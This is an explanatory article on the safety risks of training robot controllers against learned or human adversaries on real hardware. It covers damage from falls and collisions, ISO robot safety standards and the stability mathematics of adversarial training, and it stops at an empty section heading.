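# Safety risks of training robots and control systems against attacks on real hardware

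## What is online adversarial training, and what changes when the machine is real?

Online adversarial training is a method for making the controller of a robot, vehicle or industrial plant more robust. An adversary tries to make the controller fail by disturbing it while it acts, and the controller learns from the result. The adversary can be a computer program, another robot or a person. Most work of this kind takes place in simulation, but on a real machine every successful attack causes a physical failure, such as a fall or a collision.

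### A robot that learns to walk and gets pushed

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to walk without a simulator. Twenty times a second, a computer read the angles of the robot's twelve motors, its orientation and its angular velocity, and sent back new target angles. The rule that turns such readings into commands is called the policy, or controller, and here it was a neural network. The physical system it controls (legs, motors, body, and the floor they press against) is called the plant. Policy and plant form a closed loop, because each command moves the body, which changes the next reading and therefore the next command. Errors can grow in this loop. If a badly placed foot tilts the body, the policy must compute its next command from a posture that may be new to it.

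The robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning, without being shown how. At each step, the learner receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its policy to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Wu and colleagues built the reward from five parts: one for being upright, three for holding the hips, shoulders and knees near a standing pose, and one for moving forward. Each part counted only after the parts before it had reached 0.7, so the robot could not earn reward for moving forward while lying on its back. Like many learners, this one also trains a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come.

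The robot rolled off its back within five minutes, stood up some twenty minutes later and walked after about an hour. The researchers then knocked it over repeatedly with a large pole while it went on learning. Within ten minutes it could withstand light pushes and quickly get back on its feet after hard ones. The published learning curve comes from a single run, which shows that such adaptation is possible but gives little evidence of how long it usually takes.

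This is the simplest form of online adversarial training, with a person as the adversary. But the person did not learn, and could decide how hard to swing the pole and when to stop.

### An adversary that learns

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) replaces the person with a second learned policy. The idea comes from robust control, a branch of engineering that plans for disturbances as if an opponent had chosen the worst ones. Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya had applied it to reinforcement learning in 2005. Both policies observe the same state of the controlled system. The controller outputs motor commands, and the adversary applies forces to chosen points on the body, such as the feet of a simulated two-legged walker.

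Whatever reward *r* the controller receives at a step, the adversary receives −*r*. It has no other goal; in the paper's words it is "rewarded only for the failure of the protagonist", the protagonist being the controller. Write μ for the controller's policy and ν for the adversary's. The minimax objective is then

> max over μ, min over ν, of R(μ, ν), where R(μ, ν) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the controller's command, bₜ the adversary's force, and E the average over random outcomes. A controller's score is the average return it collects against the adversary that hurts it most, and the best controller is the one with the highest score. A robot that walks well but falls at the first push scores poorly.

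The inner minimum makes sense only if the adversary has a limit, called the attack budget. In the 2017 method, the budget is the size of the force. With a budget of zero, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. If the budget is far too large, the adversary can always prevent the task, so the controller has nothing to learn. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) describe the same extreme in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, where a policy that must cope with every conceivable disturbance ends up choosing all its actions with equal probability. The budget also sets the strongest attack the controller faces in training. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) capped the adversary's force at 5 in one setting and 2.5 in another, then tested the controllers at forces up to 6, beyond both caps.

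Solving the minimax problem exactly is out of reach for a walking robot, so Pinto and colleagues approximated it by turns. One round goes like this:

1. Freeze the adversary. Let the two policies act together for a batch of trials, and record the states, commands, forces and rewards. Adjust the controller so that its return rises. Repeat a set number of times.
2. Freeze the controller. Collect new trials with the improved controller, and adjust the adversary so that the controller's return falls. Repeat again.

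The next round starts with the new adversary. The walker went through 500 such rounds. Both sides have to learn, because a controller that faces a fixed adversary can simply fit itself to that adversary's habits. (Alternating updates can also be unstable, which a later section takes up.)

The adversary learns to exploit the system's motion as well as resist it. In one task, a cart had to balance a pole. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up further to keep the pole balanced, which could run it out of bounds. A push the other way would have been easier to counter, because the cart could have slowed down.

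Training against an adversary improved performance, but unevenly. With no disturbance at test time, the best walker trained this way scored 5,854, against 5,418 for the best one trained without an adversary, while a one-legged hopper did no better with an adversary than without (3,590 against 3,614). Policies trained against the adversary also performed better when the testers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground. Pinto and colleagues ran all of these tests in a physics simulator, having decided at the outset that learning in the real world was too expensive, dangerous and slow.

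During the second half of the round, the controller learns nothing, and a real robot would fall repeatedly just so that the adversary could improve. Gu, Jia and Choset (2019) applied adversarial training to a physical pendulum in *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They updated both policies from the same batch of trials, which they estimated halved the number of episodes.

### Where the attack enters

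An adversary can falsify what the policy reads, change what the policy orders, or act on the body and its surroundings.

An attack on sensor readings does not act directly on the robot's body. Suppose the walking robot is upright, and the adversary alters the orientation signal to show a lean to the left. The policy corrects for the false lean and tips the robot over. Schott and colleagues point out that such an attack affects what happens next only if it changes the policy's decision.

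In an attack on commands, the policy receives accurate observations and chooses a sensible action, but the motors receive a different command. Schott and colleagues give the example of a car whose policy commands a steering angle of α while the wheels turn by α + ε.

Both attacks change a list of numbers on its way from one piece of software to another, and a computer can do that about as easily on a real robot as in a simulator. Forces are different because a programmer applies them in simulation by changing the simulated world itself. In *Booster Lab* (2026), a training pipeline for humanoid robots, a push is a sudden change in the horizontal velocity of the robot's base, with no hand or point of contact. A simulated adversary can also alter friction or mass in the middle of a stride, and Pinto and colleagues call such abilities "super-powers".

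On a real robot, a person or another machine has to apply the disturbing forces physically. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a humanoid controller trained to resist outside forces of up to 40 newtons. In simulation, the experimenters pulled on the torso with set forces of up to 60 newtons. On the real robot, an operator applied the forces to the torso and shoulder. A force limit is hard to enforce when a person applies the force by hand, and machines can apply it with better control. Gu and colleagues mounted a second motor on the axis of their pendulum. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), Hu, Shi and colleagues used elastic ropes to tie a small humanoid to a robot arm with a force sensor. The arm could both hold the humanoid up and perturb it.

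Attacks made through software can still cause physical harm, since a false orientation signal can make a robot fall. Whether an attack needs physical contact determines the equipment required, but the danger depends on how the closed loop responds. Small attacks can be dangerous too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, found that well-chosen sequences of low-magnitude attacks can make even state-of-the-art controllers for four-legged robots fail badly.

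### Attacks on the machine and attacks on its records

Some methods called adversarial never attack the running machine. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, want a policy that survives tampering with its commands. In one version of their algorithm the learner acts with nothing worse than ordinary exploration noise, and stores each step: the state, the command, the reward and the state that followed. The attack comes later, on paper. The algorithm draws old steps from storage and asks, for each, which change to the following command would have done most harm. It then trains a pessimistic critic towards the value

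> r + γ · min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Q(s′, a′ + δ)

where r is the stored reward, s′ the state that followed, a′ the command the policy would give there, δ the tampering, ε the attack budget, γ a discount on later rewards, and Q the critic's own estimate. The policy learns to please both this critic and an ordinary one. The worst-case command never goes to a motor.

Nie and colleagues chose this route because training a separate adversary takes extra trials, which are impractical in some applications. Needing fewer trials is an obvious advantage on a real robot. But the worst case here is only the critic's estimate. If the robot has never tried a certain command in a certain posture, the critic has no direct data on the result, so its estimate may be wrong and the policy may learn to defend against the wrong attack.

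An online attack avoids this problem because it is tested on the plant itself. When someone shoves the robot at the hip, they can see whether it falls. This is the argument for attacking during operation, but discovering that a shove can topple the robot means the robot actually falls.

### What a simulator gives for free

A simulated robot that falls can be returned to its starting pose instantly, but a real one has to reset itself or be reset by a person. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, logged every attempt by a small robot arm to move a cube back and forth between a table and a tray. In the first ten-minute session, failed attempts took up 242 of the 434 seconds in which the policies were running, and a person had to step in once. The experiment did not include an adversary, which would deliberately raise the share of failures.

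Simulators can also run many copies of a robot in parallel. *Booster Lab* runs 4,096 at once in episodes of up to 20 seconds, so one full round yields nearly 23 hours of robot experience. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) increased the number of copies from about 2,000 to 8,000, which mainly shortened training time rather than reducing the amount of experience the learner needed. A single physical robot still has to gather all of that experience one step at a time.

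A real robot can gather experience only in real time, while a simulation can run much faster. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid walking policies in simulation, with pushes included, in a quarter of an hour on one graphics processor. This speed lets researchers run comparisons that would be impractical on hardware. In *The Open Ant*, a study of a small four-legged robot for learning experiments, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained 2,304 policies in simulation to compare settings, each on the equivalent of about 13 hours of walking. A single real robot would have needed more than three years of nonstop walking to gather the same experience.

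Failures can also damage a real machine, which they can't do in a simulator. Lupu and colleagues' robot wore holes in its feet and ground dust out of the wooden floor, and the dust changed the friction while the robot was still learning. A leg broke during one experiment. This damage came from ordinary trial and error, without any attack, even though the designers had oversized the motors to survive it.

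A real machine also provides fewer measurements than a simulation. Hu and colleagues note that a robot's overall velocity and the outside forces on it are readily available in simulation but hard or impossible to measure on the robot itself. Both the reward and the adversary's choice of attack may depend on such quantities.

Better algorithms have reduced some of these problems. Wu and colleagues trained a robot to walk in about an hour, and Lupu and colleagues did the same with a quite different learning method. The slowness of learning on a single robot is therefore no longer a decisive obstacle, at least for small robots and simple gaits. Failures are harder to reduce. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) still lists human oversight and physical safeguards as requirements for safe exploration, even when nobody is trying to make the robot fall.

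### Two kinds of harm

Training-time harm is damage or injury that happens while the controller is being trained, for example when the robot falls on its knee joint or on the person holding the pole. Deployment harm is damage or injury that the finished controller causes in use. For example, if training has taught the robot to sidestep violently at any contact, it may respond well to a pole but endanger a child who leans on it.

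The harm done during training doesn't determine how safe the resulting controller is. Training in simulation hurts nobody but may still produce a controller that injures people, while training on hardware may break several of the robot's legs and still produce an excellent controller. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method that intervenes to prevent falls during learning. The method is meant to make learning safer, and it doesn't change what the deployed policy can do. All of the paper's experiments are simulated, so the falls it prevents are simulated too. "Safe adversarial training" can refer to safety during training or after deployment, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

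People train against attacks mainly to reduce harm in deployment, but on a real machine the training itself causes harm. The adversary is rewarded when the controller fails, so as it learns, it more reliably finds the states that operators of a real machine try to avoid. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) counts this as a benefit because its adversary, by trying to slow or crash a car, leads the driving policy into risky states from which it can learn. This is a sound way to collect rare and useful data in simulation, but a real car would actually crash, and the adversary would get better at causing crashes as it trained. Operators can shrink the attack budget until the crashes stop, but they then lose many of the hard cases the adversary was meant to supply.

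## What can a training run break, and whom can it hurt?

A crash can cost one laboratory a plastic shell and another a leg and a month of work. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, trace the difference to two factors. They assume that a robot does damage only when it violates a safety constraint, for example by coming too close to a person. If *p* is the probability of a violation and *d* is the worst damage that one can cause, then

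> expected damage ≤ p × d

An adversary raises *p* because most of the failures it is trained to cause are also violations. The machine's weight, speed and strength mostly determine *d*, but the adversary can raise that too. Unless the reward counts damage, the adversary gets the same reward for a fall onto a knee joint as for a fall onto a mat, so training does not steer it towards the gentler fall.

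### Falls

A fall turns a robot's height into impact energy. For a robot of mass *m* and height *h*, with its centre of mass at half height, the energy is

> E = m × g × h/2

where g is 9.81 m/s². As an illustration, take two humanoids. One of 3.4 kg and 0.56 m releases 3.4 × 9.81 × 0.28, or about 9 joules, when it falls over. One of 35 kg and 1.3 m releases 35 × 9.81 × 0.65, or about 220 joules. The first fall is like dropping a litre of water from just under a metre, the second like dropping a 23 kg suitcase from a metre. The larger robot is only 2.3 times as tall, but it is also ten times as heavy, so its fall releases about 24 times as much energy. (The formula lets the centre of mass drop all the way to the floor, which overstates both figures a little.)

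A fall does more damage when the robot stops over a shorter distance, because the average force is the energy divided by the stopping distance. If one point on the larger robot absorbed all 220 joules, the average force would be 2,200 newtons if foam stopped it over ten centimetres, and 44,000 newtons if bending metal and plastic stopped it over five millimetres. Real falls spread the energy over several contacts, but a wrist or camera mount that lands first can still take a large share.

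Held and colleagues reduce *d* by limiting the torque of the motors, assuming that a weaker robot does less damage. This assumption is reasonable for the robot arm they studied, which does harm by pressing or striking, but it doesn't apply to falls. Gravity supplies the energy of a fall whatever the motors do, and a legged robot with weakened motors may be less able to catch itself.

### Collisions and overloaded joints

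The energy in a collision comes mainly from the machine's own motion and grows with the square of its speed, so doubling the speed at which a robot hits a wall quadruples the energy of the impact.

Gears make some joints especially fragile. A small electric motor spins fast but produces little torque, so designers add a gearbox that reduces speed and increases torque. When something strikes the limb, the blow has to accelerate the motor through the gears. With a gear ratio of 100 to 1, the motor's rotor resists the blow as if its inertia were 100², or 10,000, times larger, and the gear teeth carry the resulting load. *EyeSight Hand* (2024), which describes a robot hand with lower gearing, gives this as a reason why hands with small, highly geared motors are at greater risk of breaking.

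An adversary can overload a joint without any collision. On the pendulum of Gu and colleagues, the torques of the controller's motor and the adversary's motor add up when both push the same way. If the two motors have equal limits, the total can reach twice the torque the controller could apply alone, and parts sized only for the controller would be too weak.

### Heat from jerky commands

The torque of an electric motor is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. Jerky commands therefore produce more heat than smooth ones with the same average torque. If a steady torque of 1 unit produces 1 unit of heat per second, a motor that switches rapidly between 0 and 2 delivers the same average torque but produces twice the heat. A motor that switches between +2 and −2 produces four times the heat, though its average torque is zero.

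An adversary can make a robot overheat while it appears to stand still by feeding the policy false readings that it is leaning left, then right, in rapid alternation. *EyeSight Hand* notes that small geared servos tend to overheat even under continuous load. Each reversal of torque also drives the gear teeth across the small gap between them, so they knock together. If a hot motor loses strength or shuts down to protect itself, the robot may fall.

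### Wear

Some damage builds up over time. *ISyHand* (2025) describes robot hands whose motor wires run exposed along the fingers. The wires degrade as the fingers twist and stretch them, and one snagged wire can disable the whole circuit.

Figures for how long parts last are scarce. *RBO Hand 3* (2022), a paper on a soft robot hand, estimates from experience that the fingers last at least 300 hours of continuous use and the inflatable pouches at least 60. There had been too few failures to calculate an average. A part that lasts 60 hours would wear out in the third round of a training run as large as *Booster Lab*'s.

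Wear also changes the hardware while the policy is learning to control it. A slack tendon moves a finger less for the same command, much as floor dust changed the grip of Lupu and colleagues' robot. This makes the results of adversarial training hard to interpret. If the controller's return drops in the second week, the adversary may have improved or a tendon may have stretched, and researchers can't tell which from the return alone.

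### What more falls cost in repairs

The factor *p* can matter more than the severity of any one fall. In a second illustrative case, a robot goes through 1,000 training episodes, and one fall in 50 needs a repair.

| | Without an adversary | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes that end in a fall | 2% | 20% |
| Falls in 1,000 episodes | 20 | 200 |
| Expected repairs | 0.4 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one repair | 33% | 98% |

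The last row assumes that each fall has an independent one-in-50 chance of damaging the robot. The robot will probably finish the run undamaged if the laboratory trains it without the adversary, but with the adversary the laboratory should plan for several repairs and keep spare parts ready.

The time needed for four repairs depends on the machine. A user of the RBO Hand 3 can replace a finger or a pouch with three wrenches in at most ten minutes, so four repairs would take at most forty minutes. If a humanoid has to go back to its manufacturer for a week each time, four repairs take four weeks. The example also holds the risk per fall constant, which may underestimate the number of repairs. If the adversary's attacks made falls harder, so that one in 25 needed a repair, the expected number would be eight.

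### What has broken so far

In the largest experiment in deliberate crashing, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) had a small hobby drone take off and fly straight in a random direction until its accelerometer registered a collision. The drone then returned to its starting point and flew in another random direction. *Learning to Fly by Crashing* reports 11,500 collisions in 20 indoor environments over 40 hours of flight, or about one every 13 seconds.

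A neural network learned when it was safe to fly straight ahead, using the camera images from before each impact. The researchers then let the learned policy fly the drone, so new collisions came from cases it still got wrong. In a corridor with glass doors, the trained drone flew an average of 27.9 metres before hitting something, compared with 3.1 metres for a method that estimated depth from the image and 84 metres for a human pilot. In a plain hallway, the drone flew farther than the human pilots, 115.2 metres against 95.7.

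The drone in this experiment learned without an adversary. Thousands of collisions were tolerable because *d* was tiny. A protective hull kept objects away from the rotors, and Gandhi and colleagues called the cost of even a catastrophic failure negligible because hulls were cheap and easy to replace. The result is weak evidence about a machine whose falls release 220 joules. Gu and colleagues cite the drone study and doubt that real machines in general can realistically learn by crashing.

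The policy in OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) learned entirely in simulation, but running policies on the physical hand still caused heavy wear and broke parts over time. A larger wrist pulley made its tendon last more than three times as long, and better tensioners extended the life of the finger tendons by a factor of about five to ten. The team also set each motor's torque limit manually, as low as it could go while the fingers still reached their commanded positions. This prevented breakage better than the team's automatic methods did. A monitoring system checked for faults such as breaking tendons in real time. The improvements in tendon life are ratios rather than hours, so they don't give a repair rate for the example above, but they do show that breakage was common enough to justify redesigning parts.

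Humanoids have broken in public, though the evidence is thinner. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video from practice runs for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. A robot sprinted past the finish line, hit a padded wall at full speed, stumbled backwards and fell, and sparks burst from its hip. The padding softened the collision with the wall but couldn't prevent the fall. Several camera angles suggest that the video is real, though Landymore's outlet could not confirm it.

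In October 2026 a newly unveiled Unitree humanoid, the H2-X, lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a demonstration in Hangzhou, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). A day earlier, Unitree had released a video of the robot flipping off a platform about four metres high. The robot broke while doing what its operators wanted, at the edge of its abilities. The article doesn't mention an adversary or say that the robot was learning at the time.

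### People who reset, hold or push the robot

Training brings people close to the robot. Someone resetting it after a fall has to approach while it still has power and may still be moving its legs to get up. The legs can sweep or trap a hand. Someone holding the robot by a rope or handle to stop it falling may suddenly have to take its weight. A person who pushes the robot stands within its reach when it is most likely to step or swing violently.

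Replacing the pusher with software removes only the last of these risks. In the example above, the adversary raises the number of falls from 20 to 200, and if the robot can't get up by itself, a person has to approach it 200 times.

Industrial robots have injured people in similar situations without any learning involved. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, which draws on a US workplace safety record, describes an accident in February 2019. A worker went inside a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door, and a robot arm struck the worker and ruptured their intestines. Nothing in the record points to a learning controller or an adversary, but the worker was going up to a machine that had stopped working properly, as people constantly do during a training run.

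A humanoid robot nearly injured its operator during a routine test in Shaoxing, China, on 7 September 2026. The robot suddenly kicked the remote control out of the operator's hand, and the operator dodged a second kick and was unhurt. The Russian state broadcaster RT en Español reports in *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) that the developers blamed either a fault in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor. iefimerida.gr's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026), which appears to describe the same test, identifies the robot as a Unitree machine and reports that it nearly hit the engineer in the face.

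Neither report mentions an adversary or learning during the test. Still, if the sensor was to blame, the robot was responding to false readings, as it would under a sensor attack. The incident also shows the risk of relying on a handheld stop button, which the robot can knock away.

Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025. He claims that it dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*). The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that narrowly missed an employee and punched a refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door, according to Futurism. It also alleges that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses, according to the law firm DDG.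 Figure denies the claims and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to The Rundown Robotics.

These are allegations, and the reported near miss involved a malfunction rather than an adversary. The alleged lack of records matters beyond this one company because nobody can estimate *p* without records of near misses, and the public evidence is largely viral videos and court filings. None of the cases here involves a learned adversary attacking a real machine, so they show how robots break and hurt people, but not how often adversarial training would cause this.

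### What the robot safety standards require

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1, which covers the robot itself, sorts robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and maximum speed, according to the component maker IDEC. The consultancy IBF Solutions explains that the lower class faces weaker requirements for its safety controls. This approach suits a learning machine fairly well, because the classes depend on what the hardware can do rather than on what its current program usually does.

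Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the whole installation, including the people around it. It requires a risk assessment for contact between moving parts and operators. It also takes in the rules for robots that share space with people, which used to stand in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. There are two main rules for people near a moving robot:

- **Power and force limiting** allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can hit or press. Robots that work this way usually need no safety fence.
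- **Speed and separation monitoring** aims to prevent contact. As InMotion's *Cobot Safety* describes it, the robot adjusts its speed to the measured distance from a person and stops if that distance falls below a minimum.

The minimum distance between a person and the robot has to allow for how far both move before the robot stops. For example, if the robot takes half a second to react and stop, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time. The distance the robot travels must be added to this.

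Adversarial training is hard to do under these rules. A person can't push a robot by hand from outside the minimum distance, so separation monitoring would stop the robot before the first push. The remaining options are to limit the robot's force or to push it with a pole long enough to keep the person out of range. Robots that balance are harder to stop safely because they fall over if they simply cut power to their motors. In the example, allowing for the fall of a 1.3-metre humanoid could add 1.3 metres to the safe distance.

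Manufacturers have begun to account for this in their designs. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people in September 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling shortens any fall that follows, but a robot that kneels whenever someone approaches can't learn to withstand that person's push.

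The standards body BSI has pointed out that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and that existing industrial standards don't cover the hazards of robots that must balance actively. A standard for such robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put its completion in mid-2028. The draft covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out airborne robots, so it would not apply to experiments like the drone study. ISO 10218-2 also excludes uses that the public has access to (ISO, 2025).

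None of these documents appears to deal specifically with a controller that learns while its operator attacks it. ISO 10218-2 has a clause on cybersecurity, but in adversarial training the attacker is a deliberate part of the experiment. The draft for balancing robots covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer can foresee someone bumping into a robot much more easily than it can foresee what an adversary will find after thousands of attempts to make the robot fall, or how a policy that changed an hour ago will respond. The general duty to assess risks still applies in a workplace, but a laboratory has to work out for itself what that duty requires when failure is part of the training method.

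## How can an adversary destabilise a controller that is still learning?

A closed loop is stable if small deviations die out. When someone nudges a balancing robot a few degrees from vertical, a stable controller brings it back upright. In an unstable loop, the deviation grows with every step until a joint reaches its limit, a safety switch trips or the robot hits the floor. An adversary can make a stable loop unstable with pushes that start small. A controller that is still learning is more vulnerable to this than a trained one, because each update changes how strong an attack it can withstand.

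### A loop with one variable

Let x be the deviation from the target, such as the lean of a pole in degrees, and suppose the plant obeys

> x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where u is the controller's command and w the adversary's push. With both at zero, the deviation grows by 10% a step. The controller u = −0.4x lowers the factor from 1.1 to 0.7. A lean of 1 degree becomes 0.7, then 0.49, and after ten steps it is below 0.03.

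If the adversary instead pushes in the direction of the lean, with w = 0.35x, the factor becomes 1.05 and the deviation grows by a factor of about 11.5 in 50 steps (1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11.5). The adversary succeeds even though it pushes less hard than the controller (0.35x against 0.4x), because 0.1x of the controller's correction goes to cancelling the plant's own growth and only 0.3x is left to resist an attack.

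This remainder is the loop's margin. Suppose the adversary never pushes harder than ℓ times the current deviation. Then

> |x(t+1)| ≤ (0.7 + ℓ) |x(t)|

and for any gain ℓ below 0.3 the deviation still shrinks at every step. This holds even if the adversary varies its push or reverses direction, so no adversary with a gain below 0.3 can destabilise this loop.

The margin depends on the controller, so an attack that is safe before a learning update may be unsafe after it. For u = −kx, with k between 0.1 and 1.1, the margin is k − 0.1. An adversary with a gain of 0.2 is harmless while k is 0.4, because the factor is 0.9. If the learner tries k = 0.2 for one batch of trials, perhaps to save motor effort, the same adversary destabilises the system, because the factor rises to 1.1.

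Unlike a limit on gain, a cap on the adversary's force lets the deviation grow at first but keeps it bounded, provided that the motors can still deliver the correction the controller commands. If the adversary's gain is 0.35 and its push can't exceed 0.5, the push reaches its cap when the deviation is about 1.43. The push then stays at 0.5, and the deviation levels off at 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67.

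### What the adversary's effort has to cost

A trainer can also leave the force uncapped and charge the adversary for using it. Suppose that the adversary maximises

> Σₜ ( x(t)² − γ² w(t)² )

where γ is the weight on its effort (not the discount on later rewards, for which the same letter stood earlier). The controller stays at u = −0.4x, and only the state carries a penalty.

To hold the deviation at a constant value X, the adversary has to replace the 0.3X that the loop removes at each step. It receives a reward of X² and a penalty of γ² × 0.09X². If γ is below 1/0.3, or about 3.33, the reward exceeds the penalty at every step and the total grows without limit. With γ = 3, for example, the net reward is 0.19X² per step. If the adversary pushes slightly harder, with a gain of 0.31, the net reward is still positive and the deviation also grows by 1% a step, so below the threshold the objective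 directly rewards instability.

Above the threshold the total is finite. Write S(x) for the square root of the sum of all squared deviations and S(w) for the same quantity computed from the pushes. Because the loop keeps only 0.7 of each deviation,

> S(x) ≤ |x(0)| + 0.7 S(x) + S(w), so S(x) ≤ ( |x(0)| + S(w) ) / 0.3

Large pushes can therefore produce deviations at most about 3.33 times their size, and when γ is above 3.33, the adversary's penalty for such pushes exceeds its reward for the deviations.

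The best attack then has an exact solution. If the most the adversary can collect from a deviation x is Px², then P must satisfy

> P x² = max over w of [ x² − γ² w² + P (0.7x + w)² ]

which reduces to P² − (1 + 0.51γ²)P + γ² = 0. The smaller root gives the best gain, ℓ = 0.7P/(γ² − P).

| Weight γ | Gain of the best attack | Factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
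| 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1/0.3 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 3 | no finite answer | – |

As the weight falls towards 1/0.3, the best attack approaches the loop's stability margin. At 1/0.3, the attack cancels the margin and the deviation stops shrinking.

Control engineers call this threshold the H-infinity norm of the loop. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (Lee and Lee, 2025) defines it as the largest possible ratio between the size of a system's output and the size of the disturbance that causes it. H-infinity control means designing a controller that keeps this ratio below a chosen level. The ratio depends on what counts as output. If the output also included the controller's effort, weighted as heavily as the deviation, the threshold in the example would rise to √1.16/0.3, or about 3.59.

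*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) connects this penalty on effort to the attack budget, which limits the adversary's average power. The problem reduces to controlling a linear system at the lowest quadratic cost when there is no adversary, and to the H-infinity problem when there is an adversary but no random noise. To solve the case with both, the paper first replaces the hard limit on power with a penalty on effort.

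An adversary can destabilise a loop even if its H-infinity norm is low. The attack w = 0.35x works against the example controller whatever γ is. The norm only determines how much effort the adversary needs to cause a given deviation, so the trainer still has to choose a weight or a budget.

Lee and Lee's algorithm finds the weight during training by raising it when the estimated total is positive and lowering it when the total is negative. They tested it on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. On a real one, the starting weight would matter a great deal, because a search that starts too low rewards destabilising attacks until the weight has risen far enough. It would be safer to start with a high weight and lower it.

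### When both sides learn

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens to stability when the two sides take turns to learn, as in the method of Pinto and colleagues. They gave the learners ideal conditions: a linear plant, a quadratic cost and exact gradients in place of estimates from noisy trials. One of their examples has a single variable:

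> x(t+1) = 2.7 x(t) − 0.45 u(t) − 0.15 w(t), with u = −Kx and w = −Lx

The factor per step is 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L, and the cost per step is x² + u² − 2.0736w². The controller tries to lower the total cost, and the adversary tries to raise it.

The first failure comes from the initial gain. With K = −4.6 and no adversary, the factor is 0.63, so the loop is comfortably stable. Zhang and colleagues then froze the controller and let the adversary improve. The adversary's gain moved straight into the unstable region, even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰. Smaller steps can't help because the adversary's problem has no finite answer, just as with γ = 3 in the earlier example.

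Zhang and colleagues therefore require the initial controller to be robustly stable, which means roughly that the loop stays stable under the worst attack the game allows. They show that this is equivalent to an H-infinity norm below 1 once the weights on cost and effort have been absorbed into the loop. For this example the norm is

> (0.15/1.44) × √(1 + K²) / (1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|)

where 1.44 is the square root of 2.0736. The controller with K = −4.6 scores about 1.33 and fails. One with K = −6.6 scores about 0.95 and passes.

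A bad update schedule can destabilise a controller even if it starts out robustly stable. Zhang and colleagues started a controller at K = −6.6 and gave it and the adversary 100 updates each per turn. The adversary settled at L = −2.56, and the loop was still stable. They then froze the adversary and updated the controller, and those updates made the loop unstable.

This happens because the cost subtracts the adversary's effort, so that effort counts in the controller's favour. With L frozen at −2.56, the cost per step is (1 + K² − 13.6)x², which turns negative once K is weaker than about −3.5. Each step on which the deviation persists then lowers the controller's total cost, because the frozen adversary applies more force when the deviation is larger. The total falls without limit as K approaches −2.92, where the factor multiplying the deviation at each step reaches 1. A game that leaves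 the adversary's effort out of the cost avoids this flaw, but then only the cap on force restrains the adversary.

The remedy is a double loop. For each small update of the controller, the algorithm restarts the adversary from a harmless policy and trains it until it has found the worst attack on that controller. Only then does the controller take its next step. Zhang and colleagues proved three things about this procedure for linear systems:

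- If the controller is robustly stable before an update and the step is small enough, it is robustly stable afterwards.
- The adversary's search keeps the loop stable while it converges.
- The controller converges to the optimal one, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of updates.

This guarantee covers the whole training run, which training on a real machine needs. But it takes many trials, because every small improvement to the controller requires a complete search for the worst attack. In simulations, schedules that needed fewer trials usually worked from a robustly stable start, including those that updated the controller and adversary once each per turn and those that updated both simultaneously. However, some schedules with several adversary updates per turn failed from such a start, and there is no simple rule in these results for choosing a schedule.

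Zhang and colleagues also found a way to repair a bad initial controller. They changed K slightly in each direction, measured the effect on the H-infinity norm, and moved K in the direction that lowered it until the norm fell below 1. After this repair, the controller that had started at −4.6 converged with one update each. The repair must start from a stable controller and requires some way to measure the norm. A robot that starts training on its back, like the one in *DayDreamer*, does not yet have a stable controller.

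### How far the linear result reaches

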